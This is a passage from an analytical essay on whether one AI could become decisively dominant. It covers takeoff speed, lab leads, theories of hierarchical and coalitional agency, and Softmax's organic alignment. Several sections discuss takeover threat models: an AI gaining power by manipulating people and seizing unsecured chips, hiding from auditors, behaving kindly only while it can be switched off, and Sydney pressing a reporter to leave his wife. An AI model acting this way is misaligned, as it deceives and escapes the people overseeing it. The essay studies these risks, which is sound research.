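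Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level AI of this kind. That is a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. Once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

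This estimate depends on how the AI learns. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, but the AI Byrnes describes would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, so any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful. Byrnes therefore expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly in a single training run. Recursive self-improvement could shorten this further but isn't necessary.

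If Byrnes is right, Millidge's conditions become much easier to meet. If capability rose a millionfold in one year, to take an arbitrary figure, it would double twenty times, or once every 18 days. An AI with a two-month lead would then outweigh ten followers. A coalition that controlled all the large data centres couldn't stop an AI that needs only a few graphics cards.

But cheap training would also help the followers. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such an AI once they knew how, so the lead might be very short. Byrnes's answer is that the first superintelligence would find a huge supply of unused opportunities to gain power, such as chips that nobody has secured and people whom nobody has yet manipulated. Byrnes, following Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls these opportunities "free energy". Each gain would make the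 next one easier. Weaker AIs wouldn't have used up these opportunities first, because only a much more competent AI could exploit many of them.

A commenter on the post replied that the new method would first appear in an inefficient form. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a large cluster to train a weaker system that could automate much of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with language models. The commenter noted that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to far above the best players.

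Byrnes had challenged believers in a smooth takeoff to name something that would slow progress between the first impressive results and superintelligence. The commenter named computing efficiency, which might start a thousand times worse than the brain's and take a long time to improve. This seems a good answer because, although the brain shows that an efficient method is possible, researchers may not find it first. Still, a cluster large enough to make up for inefficiency already exists, so AI could pass through the weaker stages quickly.

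### How large the leads are

By late 2026 there was much more evidence about leads than when Millidge wrote. A small lead today is compatible both with one AI eventually winning and with none doing so, because, as Millidge points out, believers in a singleton also expect a close race before one AI wins.

The best public record covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most major open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, with no steady trend.

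The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for Millidge's argument. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can more easily prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may measure the lag more accurately.

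The leading companies are closer together, at least in the models they sell. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about figures Anthropic published in December, gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the real difference may be smaller.

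However, released models don't show the full lead. Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 181.8 in September and another that scored 186.3 in November. By December, no released model had matched the September one. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, which was better than GPT-6.2 Astra at predicting OpenAI's own code. Anthropic had no index score for that model, so these figures don't show which company was ahead or by how much.

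The leader can also choose to give up part of its lead. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If its rivals did not slow down too, a six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead.

### How fast AI is improving

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures that fit the simple model. It measures an AI's capability by how long a task, in human working hours, it can complete with about a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. At that pace, a leader would need to be about 18 months ahead to outweigh ten pooled followers. To do so with a four-month lead, its capability would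 have to double about every five weeks.

Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Raschka's record gives little reason to expect this, since the lag has gone up and down since 2024 without disappearing.

These calculations treat task length as a measure of capability, and progress may have accelerated since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results of an eleven-week study in which staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3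 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Doubling the pace would cut the required lead from 18 months to about nine.

The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The choice of measure also makes a great difference, so a critic and a defender of multi-scale framings could each pick one that supports their view. According to 机器之心, a later METR analysis found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. Scores on Epoch's index had not accelerated nearly as much.

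The returns to self-improvement depend on how much research AI does and how much that research achieves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures.

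This is strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming environment. It doesn't refute the rest of the argument, which concerns what happens after someone finds a better method. Automated research could even lead to that discovery sooner.

Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not speed up by as much. METR's Thomas Kwa considered what happens if the rest of research is a strict bottleneck for coding. A reader gave an example in which programmers spend half their time on other tasks that can't go any faster, so they could at most double their output even if writing code took no time. Another reader said AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Such bottlenecks would keep *p* down, but they may disappear as AI takes over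 the remaining tasks, so a figure for one year isn't enough to determine what *p* will be.

Automated research also weakens the assumption that the leader and its followers grow at the same rate. If a company keeps its best model to itself for several months, it has a better automated researcher than its rivals do during that time. No one has published a measurement of how much this helps.

### Computing power and forecasts

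Millidge expected the need for chips and electricity to slow self-improvement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to think this limit is looser than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it.

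This could help the followers or the leader. Projects without the largest data centres can come close to the frontier if they learn the right algorithms, which shortens the lead. But a company that finds a large improvement and keeps it secret could move ahead without building anything its rivals would notice. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that the figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more.

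The figures don't confirm Byrnes's much more extreme estimate. A thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4 in 2022 would be about 2×10²² operations, roughly 1/5,000 of Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes wrote that past improvements to language models are a poor guide to brain-like AI, because much of that improvement comes from the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing.

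Well-informed people still disagree widely about how fast AI will improve. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts mainly concern the returns to self-improvement. Whether takeoff is fast or slow, one project could end up well ahead or several could stay close together.

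There is less evidence on whether a leader could turn its capability into power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This favours the attacker, but the attacker could be almost anyone, since GLM 5.3 was months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Followers could use the same technique against a leader. The attacks also relied on flaws that the developer had already fixed, so delivering fixes faster would remove much of the problem. No test so far has come close to showing whether a superintelligence could disable several well-defended laboratories at once.

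No one has tested whether followers would unite in time, either. They would have to judge the leader's strength from outside, and in 2026 even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could not estimate the company's pace more precisely than to within a factor of two. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing measurements of their unreleased models, which would help rivals notice if one of them was pulling away. But the companies chose what to publish, and a leader that meant to dominate the others would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

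## Kulveit's theory of agents made of agents

Nobody knows yet whether one AI will get far enough ahead to overrule the rest. If one does, the multi-scale idea most likely to remain useful is hierarchical agency, the most theoretical strand of the Prague group's programme. It concerns how superagents and their subagents affect each other, a question that makes sense even if one power is much stronger than all the others.

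### Wholes and parts

Kulveit explains the idea in *Hierarchical Agency*, in a conversation with the AI model Claude. He counts a collective as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in contrast to predicting from the laws of physics or from what a thing was designed for. An ant colony qualifies because it is easier to predict as something that tries to feed and defend itself than as thousands of separate ants. A crowd in a shopping centre does not, because the shoppers' own errands explain its movements better. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes the two cases.

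Hierarchical agency occurs when the intentional stance is useful for both a whole and its parts, such as a firm and its staff. Game theory doesn't describe this relation well, because a firm acts only through its staff, and some of its actions are meant to change what they want.

In the interview with Filan, Kulveit returned to the example of a cult to show why this is hard to formalise. The members approve of what they do because the cult has already aligned their aims with its own. Nothing is wrong with this under a theory that measures how people fare only by their present preferences.

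Kulveit wants a formalism that represents superagents and subagents as the same type of mathematical object, so that it also applies at the next level up. It should represent beliefs, conflicts between levels, and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. He finds that existing theories each lack something. Cartesian frames, developed by Scott Garrabrant, can split an agent into parts, but the parts have no goals. In a market, traders set the price and the price in turn influences them, but buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction. Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what the brain predicts and what it senses, perception by changing the prediction and action by changing the world.

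Above all, Kulveit wants the formalism to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. His example is the human mind. Some people run their minds as dictatorships, suppressing many of their own motivations, whereas he tries to make his various desires "trust the whole".

Kindness in this sense, which Kulveit is trying to define, matters most when the parts cannot protect themselves. Kulveit told Filan that institutions treat people well partly because they need people, and that by default this would end if AI made people less useful. In a world with a balance of power, people might still find someone strong enough to take their side. A decisive system would treat them well only if it were disposed to.

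### When a group counts as an agent

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Kulveit's post, was not entirely convinced that hierarchy is the right way to look at the matter. But Kosoy agreed that someone should work out when a group counts as a single agent, and offered a toy model. In this model, an agent has intent if some combination of preferences and beliefs, true or false, would make its actual decision better than every alternative.

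Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both decide to toss. Each player has intent. The first might want the results to match but believe that the other will answer heads with tails and tails with heads. Choosing heads or tails would then never produce a match, while a toss would produce a match half the time, so tossing is the best decision. The same reasoning works for the other player.

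The pair as a whole has no intent. Nothing in the example lies outside the pair, so only its preferences among the four possible results could explain its decision. If both players toss, all four results are equally likely, so the pair can expect their average value. The best result is worth at least that much, so the pair could do at least as well by choosing it. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have had intent, since it might have preferred two heads.

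The example proves that two agents don't automatically make a third. It also shows that this definition requires little, since two strangers who both happen to choose heads would count as an agent. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, set a stricter test. Treating the group as one agent must also predict what happens when somebody interferes with its members. They start with a detailed causal model that contains every member, and then build a simpler model in which one agent replaces the group. One translation, τ, turns detailed outcomes *V* into simple outcomes *V\**. Another, ω, turns an intervention *y* on the members into an intervention on the group agent. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention that ω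 covers, these two probability distributions are the same:

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

In other words, changing the members and then summarising the result must give the same outcomes as changing the group agent directly. The group is a collective agent if the simple model is valid and the agent in it always chooses what is best by some measure of utility. Any behaviour would meet this second condition if the agent were indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also changes with its circumstances.

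They tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how each country would then vote. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in whole countries' preferences, and used its output to predict pollution as if the countries were the only players. The table compares the average error of these predictions, summed over the five countries, with the error from assuming that nothing would change.

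| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges voters for the harm their vote does to others, so nobody gains by voting dishonestly. It makes good sense to speak of what a country wants under this rule and under median voting, but it does not seem to under random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen citizen decides. This suggests that whether people form a superagent can depend on their institutions as well as on what they want. The evidence about random dictatorship is weaker, because the network may have failed to find a translation that exists.

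This definition meets Kulveit's demand that a country and a citizen be the same type of object. But in the simple model, the country replaces its citizens, so there is no obvious way to write that a country wants its citizens to be more patriotic, which was one of the things Kulveit hoped to express.

### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo's version of the theory starts with a single mind. *Value systematization* (Ngo 2023) describes how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who disapproves of lying and stealing might decide that both are wrong because they cause suffering, and then approve of a lie that causes none. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for an AI to acquire goals broad enough to make it want to take over.

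*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) suggests that bargaining between an AI's goals and its drive towards simplicity might prevent this. The goals can be thought of as subagents that look after their own interests. A goal that secured its influence early might keep it after other parts of the mind have become far more intelligent, much as adults still honour some wishes they had as children. Ngo expects Yudkowsky to object that such bargains would break down in agents much smarter than people. He replies that greater intelligence makes more mutually beneficial bargains possible, and that fulfilling old wishes takes a smaller share of an agent's resources as those resources grow.

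Ngo's version therefore still relies on a balance of power inside the mind. Ngo accepts that if the drive towards simplicity has an overwhelmingly strong bargaining position, it will reduce everything to a single goal. Nobody outside the mind enforces the bargains, and later versions of an AI may be under great pressure to break commitments that an earlier, less intelligent version made. Ngo thinks they might still keep those commitments, because an agent that betrays its past self can expect its future self to betray it too. This gives an AI a reason to be loyal to its own earlier versions, but not to people. Ngo hopes that AIs will treat people similarly, but warns against wishful thinking about this.

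Ngo later tried to describe such bargains in a way that would apply at any scale. In the standard theory, agents who merge form a new agent whose utility is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The merged agent will give all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care who gets it. One reader answered that someone with these preferences should gladly trade a guaranteed amount of cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that both would have reason to lie while bargaining, and that the loser would have reason to back out. Ngo would rather have subagents agree on procedures that nobody gains by cheating, such as "I cut, you choose".

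Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when joining a whole benefits every part. They represent each agent as a probability distribution *Pᵢ* over outcomes, which is higher for outcomes the agent favours. Its welfare from an outcome *o* is log *Pᵢ*(*o*). The whole combines its parts by multiplication, with weights *βᵢ* that add up to one:

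P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

A part benefits if its expected welfare is higher under *P* than under its own distribution. In an invented example, two friends are choosing a restaurant. Both give the Italian one a probability of 0.90. One gives the Thai restaurant 0.08 and the Indian one 0.02, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined distribution gives the Italian restaurant about 0.918 and the others 0.041 each. Each friend's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the combined distribution puts more probability on the restaurant they agree on. Averaging their distributions would instead lower each friend's expected welfare to −0.417.

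Lee and colleagues prove that agents cannot all gain in this way with averaging, or when two agents who disagree face only two outcomes. Some sets of agents cannot all gain whatever weights they are given. Even if an agent gains by joining a group, one of its own subagents may lose, just as a treaty can benefit a country and harm one of its regions. By this measure, nothing is wrong with a cult whose members' preferences have come to match its own exactly, because they lose nothing by belonging to it.

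### The agent at the top

A commenter on Kulveit's post asked if the key question was still whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy is aligned. Kulveit replied that an agent's level in the hierarchy is independent of its power. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent and the students in it are subagents, but the society isn't very powerful, and any of its members may be more of an agent than it is.

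This corrects a misunderstanding, but the commenter could ask instead whether the most powerful agent, at whatever level, is aligned. A decisive system might be a subagent of the company that built it, and the company's higher place in the hierarchy would not protect anyone. Hierarchical agency can't remove this question, but it can help answer it by clarifying what such an agent's goals are, how they might change, and whose goals they should serve.

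The commenter also thought that a group of agents is a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the first human-level AIs to have separate components that are not much like agents, while Kulveit expected these AIs to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is.

The mathematics gives the commenter some support. Lee and colleagues prove that one can split any agent in their framework into any number of different subagents, so the existence of a split doesn't show whether it is useful. Kulveit's own criterion is that the split has to help with prediction. Researchers at Google have reported debate-like behaviour inside reasoning models, which is some evidence that a split can help in this way.

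### Inside a single superintelligence

The strongest reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that a decisive system could also have conflicting parts. Kulveit imagines an AI in which one part cares about being helpful and another about being harmless. As the AI develops, perhaps by preparing data for its own further training, these parts interact and the whole changes. He compares this with people who grow up, decide some of their childhood preferences were foolish, and drop them. An AI might likewise drop a preference that people were counting on, and greater intelligence might make more of its old preferences look foolish.

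Actor-critic systems, a simple kind of AI, illustrate why looking at the parts separately isn't enough. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, and an analysis of each part alone finds no incentive to manipulate the surroundings to get more of it. Jørgensen and colleagues proved, for a one-step version, that the whole system is a collective agent that maximises reward, which explains why it does have that incentive. The argument doesn't require rival AIs, so it would also apply to a decisive system with the same structure.

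To apply such a theory to an AI, one must also decide what counts as the AI. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, names several candidates, including a single conversation, everything that runs on the same trained network, and a character that persists through several generations of models. Pando is an aspen grove in Utah whose roughly 47,000 trees share one root system. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. It is hard to get a real fight, because the person moving one hand knows too much about what the other will do. Parts of one AI might likewise be unable to hold each other in check, even if they have different goals.

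Kulveit also wants mathematics rather than a good description in words, because a mathematical definition might hold up better as AI becomes more capable. If so, the theory would be particularly useful for a far-superhuman system. Developers can train a model to be honest by having it judge its answers against its own understanding of "honest", but Kulveit thinks this works mainly because such training is light compared with the training before it. With much more of it, he expects the model's understanding of the word to drift and the results to become pathological.

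### Whom it would serve

Even an AI with no internal conflicts would have to serve people who have them. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, give two examples. In the first, someone asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work, and it starts making them care less about friends, family and art. In the second, someone asks an assistant to choose a holiday for them and their partner. It works out that after years of reflection they would want to separate, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke the quarrel. Each assistant is aligned under some definition, since the first does what its user asked for and the second does what it thinks its user would want on reflection.

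Kulveit and Hadshar interpret a well-known failure in the same way. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted a sensational story and got one, and Microsoft wanted the chatbot to be engaging, even though the behaviour looks like plain misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar don't claim Sydney understood any of this. They argue that if developers don't specify how an AI should handle divided wishes, almost any behaviour will count as aligned with something.

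Leaving this problem to a later, more capable AI would require that AI to represent divided people fairly from the start. Kulveit and Hadshar consider letting people deliberate for thousands of years in a protected environment, but argue that an AI would already need to be well aligned to arrange this reliably. They also discuss a theorem by the researcher Andrew Critch about an AI that serves several people with different beliefs. If the AI never passes up a chance to benefit one of them without making the others worse off, it must increasingly favour the person whose beliefs predict events best. Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel, because people could lose their say for being bad at forecasting.

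Yudkowsky recognised the problem long ago. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit believes this aims at the right problem but notes that it has no equations. Kosoy suggests that a theory of collective agency might make the problem easier by showing that one can treat a divided person as a single agent. It would be harder to treat humanity as a whole this way, because its disagreements are far deeper.

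### From a theory to a method

None of this work provides a method for aligning a superintelligence. In his interview with Filan, Kulveit said his group had not yet found a formalism and called the search for one a moonshot. Jørgensen and colleagues still lack a general theory of when collective agents will emerge.

Lee and colleagues come closest to offering a method. Training a model to be benevolent can make it easier to draw out the opposite character, which some researchers call Waluigi, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if developers give more weight to the benevolent part of a model while keeping its overall behaviour nearly the same, the antagonistic part must offset the change. They also prove that deliberately drawing out this part and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the good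 part alone.

These results hold approximately for small changes to a model, but an AI that redesigned itself could change far more. The theorems also take the division into parts as given, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that anyone could find these parts in an actual neural network.

Even a precise definition of kindness would leave much of Yudkowsky's technical problem unsolved. Developers would still have to train an AI to be kind in that sense and keep it kind as it became more capable. They would also have to tell a kind AI from one that merely behaved kindly while people could still switch it off.

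## Softmax's organic alignment

Kulveit wants to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, while Emmett Shear wants to train AI systems that care about the whole they belong to. Shear co-founded the video platform Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. He now runs Softmax, a San Francisco company he founded with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. According to the launch article *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment*, the company began with ten people, and Shear believes the same principles govern alignment in ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body.

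### How a group comes to share a goal

Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines alignment between individuals as having fundamental goals in common. It calls alignment organic when the members of a group depend on one another and take on the further goal of the whole group's flourishing. For example, a liver cell and a muscle cell do different work, but both contribute to the body's health. The body becomes a new individual whose goals are not simply the sum of its cells' goals.

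Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Obedience works until the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax thinks this becomes more likely the smarter the AI is. Control would therefore work best on weak AIs, which people least need to control. An organically aligned agent would instead get better at aligning itself as it became smarter.

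That last claim assumes the agent wants to stay aligned. A clever accountant is better at both saving the firm money and embezzling it. A poster on LessWrong asked whether Softmax's agents would adopt cooperative values deeply or cooperate only as a means to other ends. The poster also thought Softmax had exaggerated the contrast with conventional plans, since some of them also have AI take on more of the alignment work as it improves.

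Another critic commented on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post by a researcher Softmax has funded. This critic wanted AIs that follow a specification precisely and are corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them, and couldn't see how training in simulated games would produce either trait. Someone replying for Softmax agreed that such training could never produce an AI that matches a fixed specification, and said this was intentional. They argued that any specification of what is good is a simplified model, which will break in the unfamiliar circumstances a superintelligence would face. They thought obedience would also end badly, because sooner or later somebody will give a bad order or the AI will misunderstand a good one. In their view, an AI can be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it. The critic answered that an AI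 might come to endorse following a specification, much as people endorse some of their stranger drives after thinking them over.

If Softmax could create an AI that cared in this way, people would not need a balance of power to restrain it. But Softmax expects shared goals to form among individuals who depend on one another, and a decisive system might not depend on anyone. It would have to keep caring about the group after it stopped needing the group's help. People often look after elderly parents long after they have stopped needing them, but nobody knows whether an AI would do the same.

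### What the games measure

Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents that learn by trial and error in simple simulated worlds. Each agent has to find its role while the others are still changing theirs. If this works, each group will act as a larger agent and learn to form still larger groups, until people can join too. The company's early open-source project, Metta AI, set out to study how kinship and the choice of mates affect cooperation in a grid world.

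Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a later set of games that test how good a teammate an agent is. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, AI players gather resources and run a colony on an asteroid while a hostile swarm attacks it. The players can communicate only through their movements and a few symbols, and the whole team gets one score. Softmax puts players into teams at random to see which ones raise their team's score. For example, if teams with a certain player averaged 60 points and teams without it averaged 50, that player would be worth about 10 points to a team.

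A high score doesn't show that an agent cares about its team. Helping always benefits an agent in Cogs vs Clips, so one that would betray its teammates as soon as it benefited could still come first. A more informative test would be to let one player become strong enough to win alone, then check whether it still helped. The team's goal is also fixed in advance. Softmax intends to add games with human players and games in which agents must develop shared goals, which is the step its theory depends on.

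Softmax reports no findings in its descriptions of these projects, and no published experiment has been found in which its agents adopted a group's flourishing as their own goal. Research elsewhere suggests that an agent's record in one group may not predict its behaviour in another. In a 15-day simulation of five AI societies with identical rules, the outcomes ranged from stable government to early collapse, and agents built on the same model behaved differently in a mixed society than in one where all the agents shared that model. This supports Softmax's view that alignment depends partly on the other agents in the group. It also makes it harder to certify an agent as a good teammate in general.

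By the end of May 2026, the benchmark's original software was no longer in use. A notice on PyPI, a public library of Python software, directs users to a replacement called Coworld (*cogames*, 2026). In August, Softmax's *Observatory*, a site for watching AI agents play, offered 44 games, including a new version of Cogs vs Clips. In one cooperative game, players stand on each other to reach a flag. Many other games have a single winner, and several reward bluffing.

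On its November 2026 homepage, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, Softmax invites people to enter their coding agents in leagues and climb the rankings. It still calls itself an independent research lab and says organic alignment is the purpose of everything it does. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists two essays that Bloomin and Shear published in October, one about where trust in AI systems comes from and one about the main approaches to alignment.

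Competitive games may help teach cooperation, because an agent can't learn to resist the temptation to cheat in a game where nobody can cheat. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, Agarwal (2026) argues that models became much better at programming once they trained on problems with checkable answers, and that they similarly need practice with real bargaining, reputations and broken trust. However, an agent that trains to win at liar's dice also gets better at lying. The LessWrong poster had already thought Softmax's work might mostly make AI more capable.

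### Cancers and coups

The poster also questioned Shear on Twitter. Shear said that organically aligned agents are in a "shared attractor basin", which works like a bowl in which a marble rolls back to the bottom after a small push. Getting smarter helps an agent remain aligned as long as it stays in the basin. The drawback is that every agent must keep aligning itself and may make a mistake at any step. Shear said that failed organic alignment looks like cancer and failed hierarchical alignment looks like a coup.

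The poster suggested that organic alignment might reduce the risk of large failures but cause more small ones, though Shear may not accept this description. Whether that would be better depends on how reliably the group can contain a small failure. Suppose there are a thousand AIs, and each has a one in a thousand chance of turning against the group in any year, so that on average one does so every year. If the others stop 99 out of 100 attempts, one will succeed about once a century. If they stop only half, one will succeed about every two years. AIs with similar training might also turn against the group at the same time, which would make them harder to stop.

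The poster asked Shear whether his plan would fail if attack were much easier than defence, or whether he expected AIs to absorb human values so thoroughly that this wouldn't matter. Shear answered that organic alignment needs cells that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, plus an immune system that steps in when they fail. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so any AI that aims to become a singleton "has already gone cancerous". The poster's account ends with their reply that if attackers have too great an advantage, the defence will be "paper thin" and give people a false sense of security.

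Shear's remark about singletons explains why the other members have reason to resist such an AI, but not how they could. A cancer that outgrows everyone else has in effect carried out a coup, so the difference between the two failures matters only while the cancer is small. It may also be hard to identify a cancer early, because nearly every company tries to grow, and an AI could gain a decisive advantage from a better training method without trying to dominate anyone. An immune system that attacked all rapid growth would harm healthy members, as in autoimmune diseases.

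### How far the analogy goes

Softmax describes organic alignment as the form that evolution has found most often. The poster thought this was weak evidence, because evolution can only modify existing organisms. It cannot design from above, so the lack of centrally designed alignment in nature doesn't show that it would work badly. Neither the mission statement nor Agarwal's essay answers this objection. Nature does show that organic alignment is possible, which nobody has yet shown for any method of aligning superhuman AI. But bodies owe much of their unity to the genes their cells share. The closest equivalent in AI is a population of copies of one model, which might unite much more easily with each other than with people.

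Even in bodies, the defences often fail. A tumour usually begins with a single cell, while an adult has more than a trillion immune cells. The immune system has also had hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and cells can repair their own DNA or destroy themselves if the damage is too severe. Cancer nevertheless causes about one death in six worldwide.

A society of AIs would face some harder problems than a body does with cancer. The most capable AI might start with a large share of the world's computing power. Tumours evolve to evade the immune system through random mutation and selection, but an AI could study its opponents and plan. Immune cells recognise many tumours by abnormal protein fragments on the tumour cells' surface, whereas an AI that knew what its auditors were looking for could hide it. A tumour normally dies with the body it kills, while an AI might thrive after taking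 over. Natural selection improved the body's defences as some individuals died and others survived, but humanity has only one world, so it cannot improve its defences by losing some worlds and keeping others. People do have foresight, though, so they can prepare for a kind of attack that has never happened.

The other AIs are the obvious candidates for the immune system's role. Under the conditions Millidge describes, they might restrain a member that is somewhat ahead, but not one stronger than all of them together. A second AI as capable as the first could resist it, but then the first would not be decisive. Agarwal mentions reputation, audits and institutions as constraints, but a bad reputation does little to constrain an AI that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and an audit helps only if the auditors can understand what they find and act on it. Nothing in Softmax's proposal could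 act as an immune system against a decisive AI, so people would have to rely entirely on that AI's own values.

The other members would have to act earlier, and Shear gives reasons to think they might not have long. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a Complex Systems podcast episode recorded in July 2025, he said that AI able to make more AI would be "wildly powerful" and compared it to the beginnings of life and language. Life spread from a single cell across the Earth, and language enabled humans to take over the planet. Shear remarked that other creatures had better hope to be among the things humans like. In both cases, nothing already there acted as an immune system and stopped the newcomer.

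### If one AI dominates anyway

Agarwal comes closest to discussing a single dominant AI. The essay begins with a poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red do. AI models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red, which is safe for the individual whatever the others do. Agarwal doesn't consider these results conclusive, but worries that training on mathematics and code will teach models to work out their own best move but not how a group could do better together.

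Everyone in the poll has one vote. If one voter instead had 60 per cent of the votes, the others could all cooperate and still die if that voter pressed red. Agarwal prefers a world of many limited agents partly for this kind of reason, since people might get only one chance to align "one highly-powerful monolithic intelligence". The essay admits that groups in nature and history have also produced cancers, arms races and slavery, and that many competing AIs might quickly learn to betray others and hide their motives.

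Agarwal adds that even a single dominant AI would belong to a cluster with people, companies, governments and the AIs it created. This is true, but belonging to the cluster wouldn't give the others any power over it. Training the AI to cooperate would help only if it made the AI care about the others even when it no longer had to cooperate with them.

### Who belongs to the whole

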